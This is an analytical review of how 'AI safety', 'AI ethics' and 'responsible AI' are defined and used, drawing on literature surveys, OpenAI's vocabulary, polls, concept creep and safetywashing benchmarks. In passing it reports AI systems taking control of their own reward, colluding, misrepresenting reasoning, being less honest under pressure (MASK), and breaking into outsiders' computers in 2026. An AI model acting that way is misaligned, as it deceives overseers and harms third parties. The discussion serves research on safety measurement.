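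Japan's AI Safety Institute has kept both its name and a wide definition of safety, which includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Under that definition, a model that treats women worse than men has a safety problem. In the UK, the same problem would be a matter for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but not for its AI Security Institute, although both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists ten matters of critical importance.

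China also signed the declaration, but the British institute's change of name could be lost in Chinese translation. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. A translator who relied on it would give the London institute the same name before and after February 2025. Someone translating *ānquán* in a Chinese policy paper into English has to choose a word, and the choice may suggest to British or American officials that Beijing is worried about accidents, or about enemies, when the Chinese text doesn't specify which. Officials would learn more from the policy paper's list of risks than from its title.

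## How the labels are used in research papers and company documents

Several teams have studied how researchers and companies use these labels by searching thousands of papers and hundreds of company web pages for "safety", "ethics" and related words. Each team first had to decide what belonged to "safety", and some of the results follow from that decision.

### Peer-reviewed work on AI safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating AI safety as mainly the study of existential risk. They fear that this view keeps out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. To see what the field works on, they searched two indexes of academic publications in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word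 beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. Then they discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

They sorted these papers by the risks they address. From the most common to the least, the risks are:

- Noise and outliers: a system makes mistakes because its data are messy or unusual.
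- Lack of monitoring: people cannot tell what a system is doing or why.
- Misspecification: designers misunderstand what the system has to do.
- Lack of control: a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want.
- Unsafe exploration: a system does damage while learning by trial and error.
- Adversarial attacks: someone feeds the system inputs or training data meant to mislead it.
- Changing conditions: the world stops resembling the training data.
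- Undesirable behaviour: an agent rewrites its own code, for example, or takes control of its own reward.

Papers on existential risk make up only part of the smallest group. Privacy violations appear under both monitoring and misspecification, and research on attackers has its own group. Peer-reviewed safety research, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it, therefore already includes some of the privacy and security work that vendors have been moving under the safety label. They conclude that AI safety continues the older safety work of fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

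The result depends heavily on the word "robust", which machine-learning researchers use for any method that still works when some of the data are wrong. One cluster of papers in the review concerns support vector machines and random forests, two long-established methods for sorting things into classes. Someone who writes about classifying photographs despite a few wrong labels may not think she works on AI safety, even if she mentions safety as a motive. So the review is good evidence of how much published work bears on the safety of AI systems, but weaker evidence of what people mean by "AI safety".

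The search also missed many of the places where people worried about extinction publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that much safety research first appears as preprints, which they included only when citations led to them, and that parts of the community hold their discussions on online forums such as LessWrong. Their figures are enough to refute the claim that AI safety is only about existential risk, but not to establish how much of the field is devoted to it. The figures also predate most research on current language models.

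### Shared and separate concerns

For their 2026 comparison of the two literatures, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reused those 383 papers and added 1,397 from a list of laboratories and other sources, to set against the 1,770 from ethics conferences. One of the two researchers then went through all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, drawing on lists of 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. The annotator did this once with only the list for the paper's own field and once with both lists, so that an ethics paper could receive a safety category and vice versa. The second pass turned up seven concerns that the fields share, though they often approach them differently:

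| Shared concern | Emphasis in the ethics papers | Emphasis in the safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Looking inside the model to understand, monitor and control it |
| Getting the requirements right | Misunderstandings between people and systems, and biases that emerge in use | Wrong assumptions about what the system should do or can do |
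| Benchmarks | Whether they measure fair outcomes | Whether they measure weak performance, misuse and loss of control |
| Governance | Who is liable and accountable | Technical reliability over the system's whole life |
| Where the data came from | Transparency, intellectual property, illegal or abusive content | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Changing conditions | Whether the system stays fair | Whether it keeps performing |
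| Malicious use | Unethical commands to AI systems and, lately, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned data |

Other concerns appear almost entirely in one field or the other. The ethics papers cover management of workers by algorithm, unequal effects of climate damage, automated decisions that people cannot contest, and the collection of data without consent. The safety papers cover outsiders who tamper with a system's reward, and systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or misrepresent their reasoning. The case of the patients whose hospital records trained an AI without their permission therefore falls under the ethics papers, which is consistent with how most definitions of AI safety struggled to cover it.

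The two fields also differ in their remedies. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety papers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which no ethics paper did. When both fields want explanations, ethics researchers tend to want them to hold someone accountable for failures, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures.

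Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists from the two fields matched. The fields have grown more alike over time, with safety papers moving towards the average ethics paper. They note that part of this change may come from researchers' growing use of AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose sound similar.

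The method of collecting papers builds some of the division into the data. A study of bias by one of the listed laboratories counts as safety, while a study of jailbreaks at an ethics conference counts as ethics. Comparing the two sets therefore partly means comparing laboratories with conferences, and laboratories that build large models are likely to write more about how those models work internally. The overlaps are more reliable than the differences because they appear despite this sorting. But they rest on one person's reading of abstracts, and an abstract may mention accountability or robustness only in passing.

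### How the camps deal with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the ethics and safety camps handle their disagreements:

- Radical confrontation: each side tries to discredit the other. At its best this exposes hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
- Disengagement: researchers avoid the argument and call for a return to technical work. This keeps the peace but leaves crude stereotypes in place, for instance that ethics is only about fairness formulas.
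- Compartmentalised coexistence: the camps share conferences and committees but keep to their own subjects, so problems that fall between them get lost.
- Critical bridging: people from both camps state where they disagree and look for particular problems to work on together, such as a joint evaluation of a model.

They favour the last mode, and think it should start with shared problems rather than shared values. They use the table of shared concerns to argue that such problems exist. They arrived at the four modes by reflecting on the dispute and didn't sort the 3,550 papers by mode, so nobody knows which is most common. Compartmentalised coexistence describes how the British government organised the Bletchley summit, which left bias to other bodies.

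Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that bridging the camps also has a drawback. They choose problems on which the camps can agree, which leaves out cases where the camps want incompatible things. In those cases, confrontation may do more good than a weak compromise.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how separate the two fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Only 9.5% matched keywords from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If those authors had chosen partners regardless of field, the figure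 would have been about half.

Roytburg and Miller must have either left mixed authors out of the 83.1% calculation or assigned each of them to a camp, even though the same keyword scoring classes 51% of these authors as a mixture of safety and ethics. The separate figures, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to give 83.1% only if there is no third group. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, they imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. If Roytburg and Miller left out the mixed authors, they excluded the people most likely to work with both sides. But one stray keyword is enough to make an author "mixed", so the 51% probably exaggerates how many people belong to both camps.

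Their claim that the connection between the two camps depends on a handful of people needs similar care. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the camps, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the effect therefore comes from a few people writing with a great many others. The distances between authors are better evidence of a real, though not enormous, separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

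### The vocabulary of one company

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied the words that OpenAI uses in public. They collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of its website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, grouped related forms such as "safe" and "safety", and counted them year by year. These are some of the counts:

| Word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
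|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI uses "safety" more often than "responsible" or "ethics". The gap was widest in 2024, when it mentioned "safety" about 25 times for each mention of "responsible", compared with eight or nine times in 2023 and 2025.

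Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contain any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces the hiring of a chief compliance officer whose job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them use the word "ethics" in the text.

OpenAI's writers use the word "ethics" more when they address academics. Of 180 research publications by OpenAI staff, often with outside co-authors, 31 (17.2%) contain some form of the word. Two of the three publications that use it most were collaborations with outsiders, and Wilfley and colleagues think that working with academics gives staff a reason to discuss ethics openly.

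They conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that questions of justice have lost out as a result. They also call this ethics-washing, an odd charge because OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics". If the company is using language as cover, it must be the language of safety. OpenAI could also address ethical questions without using the word. An article on whether a chatbot stereotypes people by their names, for example, would be about fairness even if it never mentioned "ethics".

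Wilfley and colleagues' own figures show how a word count can mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. By looking at the phrases around the word, they found that the early uses were mostly technical, so the totals are a poor measure of OpenAI's interest in regulation. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. The surrounding phrases also show that some mentions of "safety" in 2019 referred to Safety Gym, software that OpenAI had released for testing.

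The counts are also totals rather than rates per thousand words, so part of the rise after 2022 may have happened only because OpenAI published more. The yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16 mentions, but the per-article figures, 11 articles with one mention and five with two or three, add up to at least 21, so the two tallies probably included different forms of the word.

OpenAI is also not representative of its industry. Wilfley and colleagues chose it because it had a long public archive and had used such vocabulary for years, and they ask other researchers to compare other firms. A table for Microsoft, which calls its principles "responsible AI principles", would presumably look different.

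### Harms that hardly appear under "safety"

Many users worry about deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability they have handed over to a machine, and about addiction to chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for both harms in what AI developers and researchers write about safety. They first searched the technical reports for seven series of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025, and checked by hand that each match had the right sense. The reports regularly covered discrimination and hate speech, violent or sexual content, false information, and malicious uses such as hacking and weapons, but had very little on deskilling or addiction.

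Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 matched their search for safety. Ten dealt with cognition or mental health. Across the four years, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

They suggest several reasons, which they describe as their own impressions. Companies first address harms that the law already covers and that would put customers off. A slur in a single answer is also easier to spot than a dependence that develops over months of conversation, and a company that took addiction seriously would have to encourage people to use its product less.

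Other disciplines do much of the research on deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a medical journal study of doctors who did worse at colonoscopies after becoming used to AI assistance. A search of AI conferences would not find it. The near-absence of deskilling from computer scientists' safety research therefore reflects what they call safety, and doesn't show that few people study the problem.

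A keyword search can also miss papers that use different words. Chalkidis and Søgaard used only three search terms for deskilling, "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and none of them appears in the title of one study they cite, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they ask readers to trust the trend more than the exact numbers. Even if they missed nine relevant papers for every one they found, the total would be only about 5% of the safety papers.

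Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found much the same in a different sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 22 papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. They also relied on keywords and so may have missed some papers, but two teams with separate samples are unlikely to have missed a large literature.

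A language model classified 1,178 of these papers as "safety and reliability", a label that Strauss and colleagues use to include ethics and bias. They report that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found that companies have discussed discrimination in their model reports from the beginning. Both findings can be true if companies test their products for bias but no longer publish much research on it.

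These teams classified bias differently before they began counting. Strauss and colleagues, like Chalkidis and Søgaard, treat it as a topic within AI safety. Roytburg and Miller treat it as a mark of the opposing camp, AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in their 2026 study, also place it on the ethics side, but they use "responsible AI" as the name for both camps together. Whether AI safety includes bias in each dataset therefore depends on how the researchers classified it.

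### What people understand by the labels

The studies so far concern writers. There seems to be no survey or experiment that asks the public, or people who work in AI, what they take "AI safety" and "responsible AI" to cover. Some surveys address related topics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports how familiar AI experts are with ideas from the safety literature, such as the alignment problem, but not what "AI safety" means to them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) finds practitioners more optimistic about AI than the public, but its questions concern topics such as copyright, creativity and consciousness.

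The most useful evidence comes from a poll on the word "unsafe". For Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling firm surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. Only 19% trusted AI to be safe, and 65% did not. Civiqs also asked people to explain in their own words how AI is unsafe, and put each person under the concern they expressed most strongly:

| Main concern | Share |
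|---|---|
| Mistakes and false output | 21% |
| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Loss of jobs and other social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental damage | 2% |
| Cheating and effects on education | 1% |

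Americans seem to use "unsafe" for nearly everything that can go wrong with AI. Their answers are closer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition than to one based on catastrophe, and most engineers would not count job loss as a safety matter. Dependence on AI, which Chalkidis and Søgaard rarely found discussed in the research, ranks above both autonomous machines and bias.

This is only indirect evidence about the label "AI safety". Civiqs asked in what ways AI is unsafe, which invites people to list whatever they dislike about it. The firm left out people who said that AI is not unsafe, and it counted people with several worries under only one. "AI safety" may also suggest something narrower than "unsafe AI" does, because people may have seen the phrase in news stories about extinction or government institutes. The poll does not cover "responsible AI", which someone could take for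 a promise about a company's conduct, a set of rules for users or a marketing phrase.

Pollsters have run into the same difficulty with the term "AI". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two 2025 polls, one by Ipsos and one by Pew. In the Ipsos poll, Americans were almost evenly split on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the costs. In the Pew poll, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. Second Raven attributes the disagreement to what people think "AI" means.

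A simple survey experiment could test what people think the two labels cover. It could tell half of a sample that a company has an "AI safety" team and the other half that it has a "responsible AI" team, then ask everyone which problems the team would handle, from a biased hiring program to a model that resists being switched off. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to an opinion survey, describes a similar test of whether people think "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" are used in different applications.

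## What a wide meaning of AI safety gains and loses

Writers on AI now use "safety" for so many things that some researchers have begun to study how its meaning has widened. Supporters of the wider meaning say it brings in people whom AI is already harming. Critics say the word has become vague, or that the people who feared extinction have lost it as a name for their concern. Others dispute that the meaning has widened at all.

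### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm, such as "abuse", "trauma" and "addiction", expand in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant children deliberately and repeatedly mistreating someone with less power. Later, people also applied it to single or unintended acts, and to acts against equals or superiors. Haslam calls this lowering of the threshold vertical creep. In horizontal creep, a word spreads to new kinds of cases, as "bullying" did to adults at work, shunning and online messages.

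Fearnley and Habli think the same thing has happened to "safety" in AI. They measure the word's shift in meaning from its use in safety science, which has a traditional list of harms to human health, property and the environment. They chose this starting point because many writers see AI safety as a continuation of safety science, industrial standards use safety science's definition, and people in that field broadly agree on what safety means.

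They find horizontal creep towards systemic injustice, such as hiring programs that disadvantage one race or fake news that erodes trust in democracy, and towards existential risk, such as a superintelligent system that takes control of weapons or infrastructure. Vertical creep has lowered the threshold for harm to health. Engineers used to count death, injury, trauma and burnout, but researchers and regulators concerned with AI now also count anxiety, isolation and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

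Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep largely to the technology. The control system of a nuclear power station had clear boundaries and well-understood ways of failing. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything and can adapt to each one's weaknesses, so it can cause kinds of harm that were improbable with older machines. They also cite concern for vulnerable users, since a conversation that hardly affects most people may be dangerous for someone with depression.

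How far the meaning of "AI safety" has widened depends largely on the starting point. The people who popularised the term around 2015 started with extinction and moved towards ordinary accidents, so they did not extend it to cover existential risk. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, as well as tracing a change over time. Their evidence clearly shows that AI researchers list more harms than safety engineers do, but it is weaker on how the list grew. It is also odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since killing everybody is an extreme case of damage to human health. The new kind of harm is the loss of human control over the future, which could happen while everyone stayed alive and well.

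### What Fearnley and Habli think the creep is good for

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether widening the meaning of AI safety is progress, but they describe two benefits. One is that risk assessors will look beyond the model and its data to the setting where people use it, and will notice how risks combine. For instance, a lonely user who has become attached to a chatbot may be more likely to believe its bad medical advice, and an assessor who checks only the accuracy of the advice would miss that.

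The other benefit is that developers have to be more explicit in their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea came from the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Most safety cases have been about physical harm, so their writers seldom needed to explain which harms they meant. Now that safety may include distress, discrimination or loss of control, a developer has to state which of these the case covers, why they matter for this system, and to whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

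A wide meaning gives people a reason to be specific, but it doesn't oblige them to be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, chosen using a definition close to the aim rule, under which AI safety is any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The makers of only 72 tests (34%) had stated which risks they left out. The wide definition had not produced wide coverage either, since 170 tests looked only for known kinds of failure, mostly with fixed questions.

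### The argument for an expansive definition

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the best-known case for width before the Bletchley summit. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) urged the British government to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, gave the institute's reasons. They pointed out that "AI safety" was not an established term, and sorted the harms it might cover into four groups:

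- Accidental harms: a self-driving car crashes, or a program that sifts job applications discriminates.
- Misuse: someone uses a chatbot or an image generator to spread false information.
- Supply-chain harms: companies building AI treat workers badly, damage the environment, or take personal data or other people's work.
- Structural harms: AI concentrates economic power, or a mass of false information weakens democratic institutions.

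Their main argument was that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international control, although existing systems were already doing harm. This was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because models broke into outsiders' computers in the summer of 2026, giving even someone who cares only about loss of control a reason to worry about existing systems. Davies and Birtwistle's related point remains more persuasive. They said that risk depends closely on where people use a system and does not simply grow with its abilities, so a rule for "frontier" models alone would miss an old program put to a new and unsuitable use.

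They also compared AI with medicines, air travel and food, which have safety regimes that they say exist to protect public trust and "core values". But their example of a value that food safety protects is keeping food affordable, and food safety inspectors do not control prices. The food comparison therefore supports a narrower meaning of AI safety than they wanted.

Davies and Birtwistle argue that attention to one kind of harm need not take attention away from another, because testing before release, holding developers to account and involving the public all help with many risks. This is largely true of laws and institutions, since a single law can require a company to hand over a model early for every kind of test. It is less true of people, because a biologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen is unlikely to be able to judge whether the model treats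 loan applicants fairly.

They also ask whose safety is at stake. Deepfake pornography mostly harms women, and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly harm poorly paid workers in poorer countries. An official who ranks harms without consulting these people may rank the harms they face too low. An official using a narrow definition could also consult them, but would have less reason to.

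### Lazar and Nelson

*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, argues that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate. It argues that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers. Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She and Lazar say that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values.

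Lazar and Nelson make two claims, and someone could accept one without the other. The first is that nobody can tell how dangerous a system is without studying its setting. The second is that damage to justice or democracy is itself a failure of safety. A traditional engineer would agree that the safety of a hospital's dosing assistant depends on how tired the nurses are, and might still say that safety means keeping patients from injury. Lazar and Nelson need a separate argument for the second claim. Pointing to the importance of justice is not enough, because something can be important without being a matter of safety.

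The claim about method has had some practical effect. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

Nelson also disputes the history of the term. She told the news site Semafor that it has always included a mixture of issues and that other people are trying to narrow it (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). In her account, academic researchers first worked out the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. She says the UK's AI Safety Institute then tried to restrict the subject to technical questions about future systems, while Kamala Harris's speech in London kept the broader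 American meaning.

Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade, only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", and that people who worked on bias thought they belonged to a different field. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the rival camps, gives another version, in which the phrase used to mean practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Nelson's and Albergotti's accounts are easier to reconcile if Nelson is describing the work and Albergotti the phrase. People were studying harmful algorithms without calling it AI safety. Nelson is less accurate about the British institute, whose founding paper listed bias, privacy and psychological harm among its subjects. Her description fits the Bletchley summit's agenda better.

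Even if she were right about the history, that would not settle what the word should mean now. Not everyone who shares her concerns wants the word, either. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that although many people applauded Harris for mentioning present harms, her speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI". The title of his piece suggests that he thinks campaigners should resist the term's appeal.

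### "All values under the sun"

John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the summit that its declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli cite this as a worry about overloading the field. In his full remarks, in University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), Tasioulas is more open to a wide meaning, and hopes that the stretching amounts to an admission that the focus on existential risk was too restrictive.

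Tasioulas returned to the subject with the political scientist Hélène Landemore and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt in The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration*. They object more to the lack of order in the declaration's list of values than to its length. The list puts privacy alongside human rights, though privacy is a human right, and fairness alongside ethics, though fairness is part of ethics. It also includes human oversight, which is a process rather than a value. It gives governments no guidance on which items matter most or what to do when they conflict. They think "safety" served as a politically neutral banner under which industry, government and campaigners could meet. They had also feared that the word would make regulation look like a technical problem for experts, when the people affected should have a say.

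### Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety

Albergotti objects to giving one institution too many different responsibilities. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent workplace discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, ensure the safety of businesses' products and cut carbon emissions. He thinks some people are asking for much the same thing in AI, and that the people who keep criminals from making bioweapons should not also have to decide how ethnically diverse a chatbot's pictures are.

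Product safety, one of Albergotti's examples, weakens his argument. It counts as safety by anyone's definition, and OSHA doesn't handle it because OSHA's job is to protect workers. The limits of OSHA's remit therefore come from the word "occupational" and are little evidence of what "safety" means. Americans speak of food safety, aviation safety and product safety without expecting one agency to handle all of them. Albergotti's comparison is a good argument against giving one body every task, but he uses it to reach a different conclusion, that we should not put all the effects of AI under one term.

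AI also differs from a workplace in a way that supports his opponents. A factory can fix its hiring policy without touching its machines, but a language model's biased answers and its advice on weapons come from the same training, and the company releases them together. A review of the whole model before release is therefore useful, even if specialists run the separate tests.

Albergotti's political argument is better. Shortly after Google's Gemini model drew America's founding fathers as Black, he warned that people would attack all AI safety work if it included disputed questions about diversity. He quotes Mike Solana, an investor and critic of content moderation, who thought the confusion of terms was deliberate. By June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side understands differently.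 David Krueger has since written that the Trump administration and technology interests use AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. He also guessed that bias researchers were broadening the word "safety" to destroy work on preventing extinction. He offered no evidence of such a motive, and people who want help for victims of biased software have an obvious reason to use a word that attracts money. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute more modestly suggested saying "deepfakes" when one means deepfakes.

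### Krueger and the return of the narrow meaning

Krueger's complaint differs from Albergotti's because the people who wanted a wide meaning in 2015 were on his own side. He thinks their bid for respectability partly worked but diluted the term. When Krueger joined the UK institute as a research director, his counterpart, Yarin Gal, described himself as an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. A government or funder could not have told that the two men had different concerns if both had simply been called AI safety researchers.

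The community also tried "short-term" and "long-term" safety. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* criticizes that pair for grouping AI ethics with work on car crashes, though the two fields were almost entirely separate, and for assuming that extinction was a distant danger, which Krueger thinks is less and less likely. The narrower word "alignment" has changed its associations too. A researcher recently told Krueger that he did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

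He thinks that the narrow meaning has returned and that the confusion has not done much damage to the discussion overall. His history is evidence that widening a term's meaning can hide a concern for some years, and that people who care enough about it will coin another name. But it is one participant's recollection, and it can't show how much funding or attention the concern lost in the meantime.

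### Safetywashing

A company can also gain from a loose meaning by presenting ordinary improvements as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easy this is. They took 26 chat models and a dozen tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. From the results they calculated the single scale that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%, and gave each model a capabilities score on it. Then they checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using a rank correlation that runs from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

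| What the benchmark is for | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer ("alignment") | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Research on supervising AI that knows more than people do | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
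| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the last row shows that more capable models contain more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed general ability, so a company can improve them simply by training a larger model.

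The way a test calculates its score can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model says it is *c* sure of its answers and is right a fraction *p* of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, where lower is better, then works out as

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that says 60% and is right 60% of the time is calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that says 95% and is right 85% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score, about 0.14, because it is right more often. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a 20.1% correlation.

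Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing, in which capability work passes as safety work. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. None of these requires a wide definition of AI safety. The benchmarks whose scores rose with models' general ability included those for alignment and for supervising superhuman systems, which matter most to people worried about superintelligence. Scores on most of the bias benchmarks did not rise with ability, so adding bias to AI safety does little to encourage safetywashing. Adding truthfulness or reliability does more, because a model that gets more answers right will look safer on both.

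Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as a set of goals that can be measurably separated from general progress. This is a sensible way to decide where extra safety researchers are needed, since a problem that larger models will solve anyway needs fewer of them, but it is a poor way to judge whether a product is safe. If a hospital's assistant stops recommending fatal doses because the company trained a better model, the patients are safer. As Ren and colleagues admit, a low correlation with general capabilities also doesn't prove that a safety test is any good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a low correlation too.

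### What later tests found

Researchers have since shown that some safety properties can be measured separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) splits "truthfulness" into accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are true, and honesty, meaning whether it states what it believes when pressed to lie. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% between computing power and honesty.

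Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of the benchmarks may be bad, or their makers may have meant different things by the same word. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of bias, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for using one part of BBQ as a measure of safety. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

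The trouble extends to tests of AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several such tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five real models that could tell safe records from unsafe ones. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. Of the 18 models that took both tests, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B looked the safest on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one too weak to finish it.

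Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about all such correlations. They found an apparent trade-off between the two tests with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18 (+0.02). Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their largest correlations are probably sound, but a ten-point difference between two benchmarks may mean little.

### Which meaning the public hears

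In the autumn of 2026 the argument over AI safety spread well beyond researchers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined other company heads in calling for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide published that month, sorts the participants into factions. It defines "safetyists" by their fear of catastrophic or existential outcomes and treats AI ethics as a separate faction, concerned with bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. It places even child safety under the populist right, along with job losses.

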